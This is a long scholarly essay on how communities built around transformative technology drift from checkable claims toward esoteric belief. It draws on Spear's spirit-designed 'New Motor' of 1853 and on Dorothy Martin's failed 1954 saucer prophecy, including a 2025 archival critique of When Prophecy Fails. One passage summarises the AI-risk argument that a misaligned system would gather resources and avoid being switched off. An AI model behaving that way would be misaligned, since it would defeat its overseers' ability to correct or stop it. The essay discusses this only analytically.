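# How communities built around transformative technology drift toward esoteric belief

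## What millenarian, esoteric and cult-like mean

Many groups have expected a new technology to remake the world, and a few have also come to believe in spirits, demons or secret forces. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI about as versatile as a human mind, benefits all of humanity. That is an enormous hope, but outsiders can follow its progress by using the models and seeing what they get wrong. In 1853 the American minister John Murray Spear and a circle of spiritualists, who believed that the dead speak to the living, also expected a machine to transform the world. They expected it to come alive, and they built it on instructions that Spear attributed to spirits, whom no outsider could question.

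A newspaper today would probably call Spear's circle a cult. The word covers three things that a group can have separately: an expectation that the world will soon end or change completely (millenarian), beliefs that only insiders can confirm (esoteric), and a hold over its members' lives (cult-like). Harold Camping told the listeners of Family Radio that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, by the sociologist Eileen Barker (2014), uses this as an example of a failed prophecy. A listener could believe Camping and still keep an ordinary job. Someone who sees an astrologer every week may not expect the world to change much, and a political sect can collect its members' wages and choose their friends without any prophecy or secret doctrine.

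### Apocalyptic and millenarian expectation

An apocalyptic group expects the present world to end soon, whether or not a better one follows. A millenarian group expects a sudden, total transformation of the world that will save or remake either a chosen group or everyone. Many prophecies combine the two, with disaster first and paradise after it. "Millenarian" goes back to the Latin for a thousand and to the Book of Revelation, in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the final judgment. Similar hopes exist in other religions. According to CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), Buddhist societies with millenarian beliefs helped to topple China's Mongol dynasty in the fourteenth century.

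The historian Norman Cohn, who studied the revolutionary Christian movements of medieval and Reformation Europe, wrote the classic definition of millenarianism. He described millenarians as expecting a salvation that is collective (the faithful enjoy it as a group), terrestrial (it happens on this earth), imminent (it comes soon and suddenly), total (it brings perfection, not just improvement) and brought about by supernatural agents.

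Catherine Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, found this too narrow for the newer movements she studied. Some expected salvation in heaven, some expected a salvation that was less than total, and some did not regard the agents as supernatural. Her definition keeps the imminent, collective salvation but requires the agent only to be "superhuman", acting alone or with human help. Flying saucer believers fit it well. According to the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*, they expect the great change to follow natural laws and superhuman visitors to influence it. CenSAMM treats them as a secular case covered by her definition, and its own dictionary also includes secular movements, with strands of Marxism as an obvious example.

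Cohn's fifth feature, the supernatural, matters most for people who pin their hopes on a technology. If the definition required it, a group expecting machines to abolish death would not be millenarian until it also believed in spirits. Nobody could then ask whether millenarian hopes tend to lead to belief in spirits, because the definition would already contain the answer. The definition used here therefore leaves the supernatural out.

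Wessinger also divides millenarian movements into two main kinds. In catastrophic millennialism, believers think that humanity is in constant decline and that a superhuman agent will destroy the world and build a new one for the chosen. In one variant, the believers fight the revolution themselves. In progressive millennialism, believers think that humanity is improving and that people who follow a divine or superhuman plan can build collective salvation on earth. Progressive movements are not necessarily gentle or slow. In a book that Wessinger edited, one scholar classed Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, as a progressive millennial movement.

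Some believers think they can prevent the disaster altogether, a pattern scholars call avertive. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant chanted invocations to prevent it, and other groups have prayed the rosary or turned to violence. Flood engineers also work to prevent disasters, so we learn more about a group from its methods than from this aim. An outsider can inspect a levee but cannot measure what an invocation did.

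Groups move between these types. Wessinger writes that believers who feel persecuted tend to expect catastrophe more strongly, and that a movement reconciled with society may postpone the end to some distant, unspecified date.

### Esoteric belief and drift

Esoteric belief is belief in hidden forces, beings or knowledge accessible only to people with special insight or training. Scholars of religion disagree about what counts as esoteric. In 1992 the French historian Antoine Faivre proposed four defining features: hidden correspondences link all parts of the cosmos, nature is alive, the imagination can reach mediating beings such as angels, and the believer undergoes an inner transmutation. Kocku von Stuckrad, in *Esoteric Discourse and the European History of Religion*, objects that Faivre drew these features from a limited set of sources, mostly early modern and Christian, and so leaves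 out antiquity, Islam and the modern world.

Von Stuckrad identifies esotericism by its claim to absolute knowledge, a total vision of the truth that no evidence could falsify. Esotericists say they either receive this knowledge from a higher being, as when a medium "channels" an ancient spirit, or experience it directly in a vision, a trance or a drugged state. In principle, anyone who follows the prescribed path can gain it, so it need not be a guarded secret.

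This account fits technological groups better than Faivre's does, but it is too broad in one respect. Von Stuckrad sees an "esoteric spin" even in some currents of science that aim at a Grand Unified Theory of everything. The ambition may be grandiose, but scientists still accept or reject such a theory based on experiments that rivals can repeat. Needing training to understand a claim doesn't make it esoteric either. Few people can follow a particle physics paper without years of study, yet the physicist's prediction ends in an instrument reading that a hostile colleague can also take. The case is different when the only way to confirm a claim is to go through the group's own training, and those who did so and noticed nothing are told they did it wrong.

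A group drifts when it moves from claims that outsiders can check to claims that only insiders can confirm. It can do this while still using the vocabulary of science. A bizarre claim does not involve drift if the people who make it let others test it.

Wessinger's account of Annie Besant shows how this can happen to one person. Besant was a famous atheist lecturer in Victorian Britain, a socialist and a union organizer, and the poverty she fought was visible to anyone. After reviewing a book by Helena Blavatsky in 1889, she joined Blavatsky's Theosophical Society. Blavatsky said she had received her philosophy from "Masters of the Wisdom", who lived mostly in the Himalayas and guided human evolution. Besant's aim of relieving suffering hardly changed, but society kept failing to progress, and from 1908 she lectured on the coming of a messiah, the World Teacher, who would speak through an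 Indian boy named Krishnamurti.

In 1929 Krishnamurti, who had never been comfortable in the role of World Teacher, dissolved the order that awaited the Teacher in Besant's presence. Besant believed in him until she died in 1933. She held that the World Teacher would deliver his message in unconventional ways, as she had predicted. Wessinger attributes the turn to a messiah to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. Whatever the motive, Besant no longer treated even the messiah's own refusal as evidence against her belief.

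### High-demand groups and the word "cult"

A high-demand group takes over much of its members' time, money, housing and relationships, and is hard to leave. Most people would call it a cult. Since the 1970s scholars have tended to say "new religious movement" instead. Barker's reason is that a researcher who wants to find out whether a movement abuses children or is heading for mass suicide must first define it without assuming either.

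People also disagree about what "cult" means. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) point out in *The C Word* that one speaker may mean strict control, another strange beliefs, and a third merely politics they dislike. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, avoids the label for similar reasons. Its *When is a Group a Cult?* recommends stating facts instead, for example that a movement's founder has a conviction for murder. Barker reported in 2014 that Inform had more than 4,500 religious organizations on file, and called the movements behind the well-known tragedies the tip of an iceberg. Jonestown, where over 900 people died in 1978, is a very unusual case to generalize from.

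Some scholars defend the word "cult". In *Definition of "Cult"*, the sociologist Janja Lalich uses it for a group or movement held together by shared commitment to a charismatic leader, with a transcendent belief system that calls for personal transformation and with high demands on members in words and deeds. She says the definition implies nothing about whether the group does harm. In *Cults Today*, she rejects "new religious movement" because not all of these groups are religious. That is a fair point for technological groups, since Dianetics, from which Scientology came, started as a therapy, and Leverage Research, a case from the 2010s, was a research organization. Thomas and Graham-Hyde concede that the word is useful when it helps survivors of abuse describe and recover from what happened to them.

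The term "high-demand group" is also open to criticism. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to Dean Kelley's 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing. Kelley meant it as an ideal type, a simplified model for comparing real cases. By 1979 opponents of cults had adopted it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". Laycock worries that it carries the same prejudice while sounding more expert.

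The Australian state of Victoria has just had the same quarrel. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee published *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026), after taking 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. The committee decided to keep "cult" out of law and policy, chose the term "coercive high-control group", and said that reform should deal with what groups do and leave their beliefs alone. In *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, Bernard Doherty (2026) called the new category the old stereotype by another name, and complained that almost all the witnesses were aggrieved former members, anti-cult journalists and others already concerned about such groups. He is right that such evidence cannot show how common the abuses are, but it can show that particular things happened, as he accepts for some of the claims.

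The practical answer to Laycock and Doherty is to list what a group demanded of its members: how many hours they worked and for whom, who owned the house, and what happened to people who left. Readers who dislike the label can judge the group by that list.

### Charismatic authority and the cultic milieu

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), helps explain why people accept such demands, or claims that nobody outside can check. Weber distinguished three grounds on which people regard authority as legitimate: legal rules, long tradition and charisma. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional gifts, whether or not the leader really has them. Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he allowed might have been a deliberate swindler. They also include a politician, Kurt Eisner,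 so the concept is not limited to religion.

The pure form has no appointments, salaries or fixed rules. The leader calls disciples, who live on gifts, and decides each question afresh. Barker adds that a leader bound by neither rules nor tradition is accountable to no one, except perhaps God, and can change course without warning.

But charisma needs proof. Weber writes that the proof was originally a miracle, and that a leader who goes without success for long will probably lose authority, especially if followers see no benefit. This suggests a motive for drift toward esoteric belief that Weber did not spell out. A leader who relies on a working machine or a dated forecast can lose authority suddenly if it fails, while a change that followers feel within themselves has no comparable moment of failure.

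Cult-like groups usually draw their beliefs from ideas already circulating around them. In 1972 the sociologist Colin Campbell coined the term "cultic milieu" for the loose social world of people drawn to knowledge that mainstream institutions reject, from faith healing to lost civilizations and alien intelligences. In the entry *Cult* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Campbell describes it as the place where "deviant science meets deviant religion". Its members hold very different beliefs, but they read the same magazines and pamphlets and go to the same lectures. Campbell thinks these seekers are likely to see some truth in every alternative and to experience each move from one doctrine to the next as an advance. He disagrees with John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who in 1965 described such people as "floundering among religious alternatives".

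Individual groups in this milieu tend to be small and short-lived, and people carry ideas from one to another. A group that starts at the fringe of science therefore does not need to invent spirits or energies, because some of its recruits will already be familiar with such ideas.

### Who expects transformative AI, and why

Several of the later cases grew up in or near a few present-day communities. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the forum LessWrong, and much of it is concerned with the dangers of AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, is closely linked to the rationalist community. AI safety researchers work in universities, nonprofits and AI companies on making AI systems do what people intend, and many of them belong to neither movement. Accelerationists want AI to advance as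 fast as possible and see delay as the real danger. These communities overlap and often argue with each other.

These communities share an expectation of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies are trying to build machines as versatile as the human mind. The core argument is that because AI research is mental work, such machines could do it too and help design better machines, which would do the research faster still. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that this could end in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human abilities far behind.

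Those who worry add a second step, that a system's goals may differ from what its makers intended, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. Such a machine would pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Accelerationists mostly accept the first step and either doubt the second or think the benefits outweigh the risk.

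Thelot compares this story with the biblical ones and finds the same order of events, from a broken world through prophecy and tribulation to utopia. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci had made the comparison years earlier. A forecast can have the shape of a prophecy and still be correct, so the resemblance does not support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Whether this forecast is correct depends on machines that people can build and test. Nobody would be left to confirm an extinction, but researchers can look for the earlier steps, such as AI that speeds up AI research or a model that resists shutdown, and report if they do not find them.

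### Five questions for every case

The cases run from Spear's machine to the revelations that people took from chatbots in 2025 and 2026, and the evidence about them is rarely neutral. Barker observes that members of a movement present its good side, that its opponents select the bad, and that the media look for whatever is shocking. A detail that both a group and its critics report is worth more than one that comes from either alone. With that in mind, the same questions go to each group:

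1. What did the group expect? This covers the technology, the date if there was one, and who would benefit or be saved.
2. How did it check its claims? What matters is whether people with no stake in the group could run the test, and whether a failed test counted as a failure.
3. Which step made the claims uncheckable? It may be a new source of knowledge, such as a spirit or a private experience, or a rule that doubt proves something wrong with the doubter.
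4. How was it organized? Here belong the leader's powers, the members' money and housing, and the price of leaving.
5. How did it end? Some groups fell apart within months and some ended in deaths. Scientology became a church with tax privileges, and it still exists.

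## John Murray Spear and the electrical machine of 1853

John Murray Spear's circle based much of its idea of how the dead communicate on the telegraph. Samuel Morse introduced his electric telegraph to the American public in 1844, which let messages travel much faster than any messenger. In the spring of 1848, the Fox family of Hydesville, a hamlet near Rochester, New York, began to hear unexplained rapping in their house at night. The daughters, Kate and Margaretta, worked out a code of raps for questioning the source and decided that they were talking to the ghost of a murdered peddler.

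Stolow (2006), in *Techno-Religious Imaginaries*, notes that the code was similar to Morse's and that Rochester was then becoming a hub of the telegraph network. Stolow argues that the telegraph helped the new religion in two ways. It gave spiritualists a language for what they were doing, because it had made invisible contact with someone far away ordinary. It also sped up the news, so cheap newspapers with wire reports made the Fox sisters famous, and readers started their own séance circles at home without needing a priest.

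The media scholar Geoghegan objects to accounts that reduce spirit rapping to an imitation of telegraph tapping. The caution is fair. People had talked to spirits long before anyone strung a wire, so the telegraph cannot explain the belief itself. It does help to explain why spiritualists called the contact a "spiritual telegraph", and why some of them expected the dead to be good at engineering. (Chatbots now lend themselves to similar uses: as Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, showed, a user can coax one into talking like a future Buddha.)

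Some spiritualists soon went beyond comparing raps to Morse code and claimed that spirits had caused the telegraph. In 1852 Isaac Post, a Quaker abolitionist from Rochester who had become a medium, published messages that he attributed to the spirit of Benjamin Franklin. According to IAPSOP's *Inventing the Future*, a history from an archive of spiritualist periodicals, Post's Franklin had continued his electrical experiments after death and planted the idea of the telegraph in Morse's mind. In Post's account, the telegraph was an earthly copy of a heavenly one. Morse could not have refuted this, because the spirits supposedly inspired inventors whether or not the inventors knew it.

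### The reformer and the Electricizers

Spear was born in Boston in 1804 and trained as a shoemaker before becoming a minister of the Universalists, Christians who believe that God will eventually save everyone. The fullest biography is John Buescher's *The Remarkable Life of John Murray Spear* (2006). Buescher's shorter entry in a dictionary of Unitarian and Universalist biography (UUDB), *Spear, John Murray*, describes the risks Spear took for other people. Spear spoke against slavery alongside Frederick Douglass, and in 1844 a mob in Portland, Maine, injured him so badly that he needed months to recover. He helped Lucy Faggins, an enslaved woman whose owners had brought her to Massachusetts, legally claim her freedom, and lost his pulpit in New Bedford in the uproar that followed. In Boston he worked on the Underground Railroad and looked after poor prisoners in a role that resembled a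 modern parole officer's.

From about 1852, partly under the influence of his daughter Sophronia, Spear began to follow spirit messages about where to go and whom to help. He then declared himself the "general agent on Earth" of a "Congress of Spirits", which he said included Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson and intended to remake society through him. Like Annie Besant a generation later, he still aimed to relieve suffering but took his instructions from a new source.

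History News Network's *The Further Adventures of Ben Franklin's Ghost* (2007) lists the spirits' committees, including the "Healthfulizers", "Governmentizers", "Agriculturalizers" and "Electricizers", the last led by Franklin. Toward the end of 1853, Spear announced that Franklin had sent plans for a machine in some two hundred messages. The machine was supposed to collect energy from the atmosphere, condense it and pass it on to drive other machines at no cost. Spear's circle called it the New Motive Power or the New Motor.

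Spear and his helpers built the machine at High Rock, a hill in Lynn, Massachusetts, that was already known among spiritualists. Andrew Jackson Davis, the movement's best-known thinker, had reported a vision there in 1852. Spear's chief helpers were Simon Hewitt, who edited the spiritualist paper *The New Era*, and Alonzo Newton, who edited another. The encyclopedia entry *Spear, John Murray (ca. 1804-1887)* gives the materials as zinc and copper and the cost as $2,000, a large sum at the time. A description reported by WSHU (2020), an American public radio station, compares the machine to a cross between a typewriter, a clock and an automaton, and says that Spear built a dining table into it.

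The accounts disagree about dates. Schneck (2002), in *John Murray Spear's God Machine*, dates the group's gathering on the hill to October 1853, and WSHU dates the public unveiling to the same autumn. IAPSOP places the construction in early 1854, and *The New Era* announced the project in April 1854. Most likely, work began in 1853 and the unveiling came the following year.

### From analogy to a living machine

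The belief that metal could come alive grew out of ideas that seemed less strange at the time than they do now. Davis and other spiritualists thought that electricity filled the universe and was an intermediate state between spirit and matter. On that view, an electrical device was already partway between the two.

The machine was also designed to resemble a person. Spear's spirits taught that the human mind does not produce ideas but receives, stores and distributes them, and the motor was to do the same with energy. Its parts corresponded to parts of the body, including an electric "brain" and magnetic "lungs". Hewitt liked such correspondences too, and drew up spirit-dictated buildings with a central shaft to match the spinal cord. These resemblances do not by themselves imply that the machine was alive, since an engineer can model a pump on the heart without believing that the pump is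 alive.

The circle took the resemblance literally. According to the April announcement, the motor would draw on the "magnetic life" in nature and act as a living organism, as the human body does. The circle then gave it a birth. Obeying a vision, Newton's wife went to High Rock, where for two hours she went through what the encyclopedia entry *The New Motor* calls "birth-pangs". She concluded that something of her own spiritual being had entered the machine. IAPSOP tells the same story of an associate who believed herself the "Mary of the New Dispensation", after the mother of Jesus. The group also tried to give the motor the power to reproduce, which scandalized people who had only laughed at it before.

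The birth and the new Mary made it possible to see the machine as a messiah. The circle hailed it as the "physical saviour of the race", the "Electrical Infant" and "God's Last, Best Gift to Mankind". The hope of freeing mankind was older than the machine, since Spear had spent twenty years on reform and the Congress of Spirits had already promised a new society. The motor added a single object that the circle believed would deliver it. This was a progressive millenarian hope, with free power as the means of salvation.

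Like Spear, the British socialist Robert Owen linked spirits and machines to the coming of a new age. A visiting Boston medium had converted him to spiritualism, and he expected a decisive worldwide event in 1855 or 1856 to bring about the classless society he had long wanted. At a convention in 1855 he displayed a picture of the invention he believed would make it possible, a steam-powered land battleship called the "Devastator". Its design did not come from spirits, but Owen's trust in them probably made him more willing to see it used.

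### What witnesses reported

The New Motor was a far better test of Spear's spirits than anything Post had published, because outsiders could go up the hill and see whether it ran other machines.

Supporters reported signs of life. *The New Motor* mentions claimed pulsations and some metal balls that swung slightly, and *The New Era* ran the headline "The Thing Moves!" A blog post, Week in Weird's *The New Motor* (2010), describes the motion as barely visible and the visitors as unimpressed. One critic complained that the machine could not even turn a coffee mill. IAPSOP says it did not move at all. Buescher told WSHU that Spear and his followers waited after the ceremony and nothing happened.

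The dispute over the metal balls matters little, because even the most favourable reports describe only a tremor, which a draught or a footstep could produce. Nobody on either side reported that the motor did any work, so its failure is one of the better-documented facts in the story. Spear's letters and personal papers are scarce, according to the synopsis of Buescher's biography at Powell's, so much of the rest of the story comes from people who mocked him and from spiritualist newspapers, whose editors included his own helpers.

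Spear's contemporaries also knew how to test such claims. On 30 June 1853, a few months before work began at High Rock, *The Times* of London published experiments by the physicist Michael Faraday on "table tipping", the movement of tables at séances. Faraday found that the sitters were pushing the table without knowing it, which showed that a group of sincere people could move an object and credit a spirit. One American paper, *The Spiritual Telegraph*, published a satire on Faraday in reply.

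### The critics inside the movement

Old friends thought Spear sadly deranged. Buescher writes that fellow reformers kept their distance because they feared the public would blame his "delusions" on their causes. The Universalists removed him from fellowship, and Spear, who had lost interest in the denomination, did not resist.

Davis's criticism is more revealing because he shared most of Spear's beliefs. After examining the machine, he published a long critique. He considered Spear honest and saw a higher intelligence in the workmanship, but he suspected that Spear had mistaken some of his own impulses for instructions from the spirits. That suspicion was sensible, and it applied to every medium, including Davis. In 1853, in letters to the *Hartford Times*, Davis had described a machine for controlling rainfall. He told readers that he knew no more than they did about what his hand would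 write next. Yet much of the plan came from a circular by Daniel Vaughan, who had given Davis a copy, and Davis had promised to consider it when he was next in a clairvoyant state. He admitted only that others had suggested "portions" of the plan.

IAPSOP uses the episode to show how visionary inventors combined other people's ideas, often without noticing. That would explain Spear's plans without spirits or deceit. Davis could not easily accept this explanation, because it would also have applied to his own messages. He was left disputing which messages were genuine, and no experiment could settle that.

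People who believed in spirit guidance could still invent useful things. Amanda Jones, a trance medium with a grammar school education, received two patents in 1873 for a vacuum process for canning food, and said that spirits had instructed her. Nobody could check where her ideas came from, but a patent examiner could read the method and a cannery could try it. Her canning process therefore involved no drift, whether or not spirits had guided her. Spear's motor failed the same kind of test, and the important question is how his circle responded.

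### Removal and reported destruction

On 5 July 1854, while the motor still stood at High Rock, *The New Era* published a response by Josiah Wolcott, a painter who had lived at the utopian community Brook Farm. In *Josiah Wolcott Dreams of the New Motor*, he described a dream in which people jeered at the machine and threw stones at it. It grew anyway and produced smaller machines, which produced others in turn, until the crowd began to think "there might be something in it after all". In the dream, mockery became persecution, and the machine began to win over the crowd without having to power anything.

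At the end of that summer the circle took the motor apart and carried it to Randolph, in western New York. Spear said that a mob broke into the shed where it stood, "tore out the heart of the mechanism" and trampled it. IAPSOP accepts that local men smashed it. *John Murray Spear Builds a Machine God*, a blog post from the magazine Coilhouse, notes that some accounts suspect Spear of making the whole thing up. Either version is possible. Mobs did attack unpopular people in those years, as Spear had reason to know, and *The New Era* had given the motor a lot of publicity. But a machine destroyed by a mob was also more useful to the circle than one sitting in a shed, and Wolcott had already imagined people attacking it. The move to Randolph is well supported, but the details of the attack rest on Spear's word.

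### After the failure

Spear's circle continued to believe in the spirits after giving up the machine. His followers went on to further inventions, including an electric ship and a sewing machine that would power itself. Several of these inventions depended on the motor that had not worked. *The Educator*, a collection of Spear's spirit messages that Newton edited in 1857, still had chapters on the electric motor and its uses, as the contents list of a CRC Press anthology shows.

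The most ambitious of the new plans was a "soul-blending telegraph", which Spear said Franklin's spirit had designed for him in 1854. Pairs of male and female mediums in a network of high towers would send messages between continents by telepathy. Stolow, in *telegraph*, quotes Spear's objection to the cable that the industrialist Cyrus Field wanted to lay across the Atlantic. Spear wrote that it would be too expensive for the poor and warned, "In that submarine wire lies the snake of a most dangerous monopoly." Many reformers shared this worry and took it to Congress, where lawmakers could examine prices and ownership. Lawmakers could have examined Spear's complaint in the same way, but his remedy needed "sensitized" mediums, and nobody ever built the towers.

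Spear had charismatic authority as the spirits' chosen agent, but the accounts of the motor do not describe a high-demand group, and nothing in Buescher's article suggests that he took followers' wages or punished those who left. The organization later became more closed. Spear founded the Order of the Patriarchs and the Sacred Order of Unionists, with secret societies inside them for communicating with spirits, and the Congress urged its followers to found utopian communities at Kiantone, New York, and Patriot, Indiana. From 1857 the spirits recommended free love, which to Spear meant relationships based on mutual desire, access to birth control and a wife's right to refuse her husband. This advice drove away the more conservative spiritualists and many campaigners for women's rights. It also coincided with the end of Spear's marriage and the start of his relationship with Caroline Hinckley,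 whom he married in 1863.

Spear's claims that he could read character and prescribe for illness were safer than his claims about motors. On a mission to England in the 1860s, he did both by holding a lock of hair or a letter to his forehead, according to a contemporary report in the NZETC collection. When Ralph Waldo Emerson and others told him that the power came from himself, he replied that in that case there was more in him than he knew of. He also kept working for prison reform, women's suffrage and the rights of Chinese laborers, causes that did not depend on belief in spirits.

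In 1872 the spirits told Spear to retire, and he obeyed. He conceded that his missions had "not always been promotive of immediate union and peace", but wrote that he had been helped to see a "beneficent purpose" behind his troubles, which was the redemption of everyone on earth.

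## The flying saucer group of 1954 and what failed predictions do

Spear's followers could always hope that a better motor would work, but Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, made a prediction with a fixed date. She told her followers that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before.

Neither the flood nor the saucers came, and three social psychologists who had secretly joined made the group the standard example of how people react to a failed prediction. Most readers concluded from their book, *When Prophecy Fails*, that believers respond to failure by believing harder and recruiting others. Research published in 2025 suggests that Martin's group did not behave that way.

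### The flood and the rescue

Martin received her messages by automatic writing, in which a person writes without consciously directing the hand and attributes the words to another mind. She had picked up some ideas from Theosophy, the movement that Annie Besant joined, but she believed her messages came from extraterrestrials. One of them claimed to be Jesus Christ, and Martin came to believe that she was the Virgin Mary reborn.

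In 1954 she met Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. They were former missionaries who ran a discussion group on saucers and the occult in East Lansing. Charles Laughead sent two announcements of the flood in August and September. Shortly before the predicted date, the university dismissed him for pressing his beliefs on others, and newspapers across the country began to ridicule the group.

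Martin's beliefs were esoteric from the beginning, so her group did not drift from science to spirits. The group matters here because her messages, which nobody else could check, predicted an event on 21 December that people in Chicago would be able to see for themselves.

The believers learned a password ("I left my hat at home"), prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all metal from their clothes. Martin sent them to the backyard more than once to meet a saucer. Early on the 21st, after several deadlines had passed, she wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members told the press, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside, hoping the saucers were only late.

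The group broke up within weeks. A Michigan court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter after relatives questioned her father's sanity. Martin, who feared the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, hid in a nearby suburb and then left the Midwest.

### The theory of cognitive dissonance

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Riecken and Schachter set out to test an idea about people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief. When events contradict the belief, these people feel the discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. They could end the discomfort by giving up the belief, but then they would have lost a job or a family for nothing. It may be easier to explain the failure away. The explanation is more comforting if other people accept it too, so the believers look for converts.

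The psychologists did not expect this to happen every time. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that the book set:

1. The believers hold the belief with deep conviction.
2. They have committed themselves through important actions that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to contradict it clearly.
4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
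5. The believers have the support of other believers.

The psychologists learned of Martin from a Chicago newspaper and joined her group under cover, along with several paid observers. They reported the result they had predicted. They wrote that the group had avoided reporters and made little effort to win converts before the 21st, but that afterward members telephoned the press themselves and welcomed anyone who came to the door. The book applied the same reasoning to the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, and hinted that it might explain the first Christians.

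The book got the Millerites wrong. According to Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, it said that the movement had almost disappeared by the spring of 1845. Some members went on to found the Seventh-day Adventists, and Melton notes that there were still several million Millerites when he was writing.

### What the archives contain

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher, re-examined the evidence using a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. The box holds the observers' notes, telephone logs and copies of Martin's messages. Kelly compared these with two other archives and with the saucer magazines of the 1950s.

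The group had been recruiting for months. In April and May, Martin's extraterrestrials had told her to spread the word. Parents' groups in her neighborhood objected to her talking to children about her beliefs. She told the observers that her job until the cataclysm was to gather people in. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with news of a planned book of Martin's teachings.

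Kelly also criticizes the book for classifying similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, a salesman of cemetery lots called at the house, and Martin and another member explained the prophecy to him for more than an hour. The book places this in the quiet period. On 18 December, an Air Force sergeant heard a similar explanation for about an hour and a half, and the book presents it as a model of energetic recruiting.

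That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by 18 December. The authors could therefore argue that the sergeant's visit came after a first failure. The same defense covers some of the other December evidence, but not the magazine articles or the instructions from the spring, which are enough to refute the claim that Martin's group barely recruited until the prophecy failed.

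The observers also took an active part in the group. Martin's followers thought Henry Riecken, one of the three authors, was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". At one meeting in November everyone sat meditating until he arrived, and Martin asked whether he had a message for them. Riecken told a member that he belonged to two extraterrestrial brotherhoods. He wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message at all.

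Kelly's most serious finding concerns Riecken's part in the events of 21 December. When no saucer came, Martin produced a first message to explain why. Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out, and Laughead went after him. Riecken said that his faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead replied with a long speech about everything he had given up, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside, apparently overjoyed, and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started to write. She produced the message about the light that had saved the world.

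Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the whole episode. This slightly overstates his role, because Martin had begun to explain the failure before he walked out and would probably have found some explanation without him. But nobody can tell whether the others would have accepted it if the man they most revered had stayed unconvinced.

The other observers planted evidence as well. Elizabeth Williams introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin cited the arrivals of Williams and a second observer as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later held automatic writing sessions for another member and passed off her own words as extraterrestrial messages. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, Williams told her about the study and urged her to stop. The psychologist's superior had her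 drop the case.

After the predicted date had passed, Riecken declared himself the "earthly verifier" of the members' accounts, which gave him interviews and access to Martin's sealed prophecies. In the book, a believer keeps a sealed box and refuses to break the seal even to retrieve his own papers. In the notes, Riecken seals the box himself and hands it to a paid observer. Kelly thinks the authors made up the believer's part in the story.

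### How much of the case is left

Kelly writes that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The last two claims are well supported. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw people waiting for a sign, with no recruiting and no leadership. The 1956 book attributes the collapse to legal trouble, which surely contributed, but Martin later had plenty of new students and never tried to revive the prophecy among them. As Sister Thedra, she channeled messages for decades, and her followers collected her teachings in twenty-four volumes. Kelly found no defense of the 1954 prediction in them.

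Martin and Laughead did not recant, since neither admitted a mistake. Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". They replaced a landing that any neighbor could have watched with an event inside themselves, which is an example of drift toward esoteric belief.

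Thirty years after the failed prediction of 1954, Martin still foretold disaster but no longer gave a date. She told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Melton's article opens with one of her messages from 1985, credited to "Mrs. Keech", the name the book gave her. In it she warns of winds, fires and raging floods, and promises that no harm will come to servants who obey.

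The historian Aaron Gulyas made a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to saucers after the prophecy failed. All three went on to study psychic messages in Latin America. Kelly answers that the book made a claim about one prophecy. It never said that the Millerites should have given up Christianity, so continued belief in saucers does not support its claim. Kelly is right about the book, but Gulyas's point is more useful for understanding how groups become esoteric.

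Jon Stone (2009) had already complained in *Prophecy and Dissonance* that scholars judged the theory on the recruiting claim alone, reducing a larger thesis to one sentence. Kelly also disputes that the belief lasted. His best evidence of outright misrepresentation comes from Festinger's own publications. The 1956 book rates only eight of the thirty-three people who attended meetings in East Lansing as heavily committed, and describes several believers who walked away as the deadlines passed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote that twenty-five to thirty people had believed completely and that skepticism was rare.

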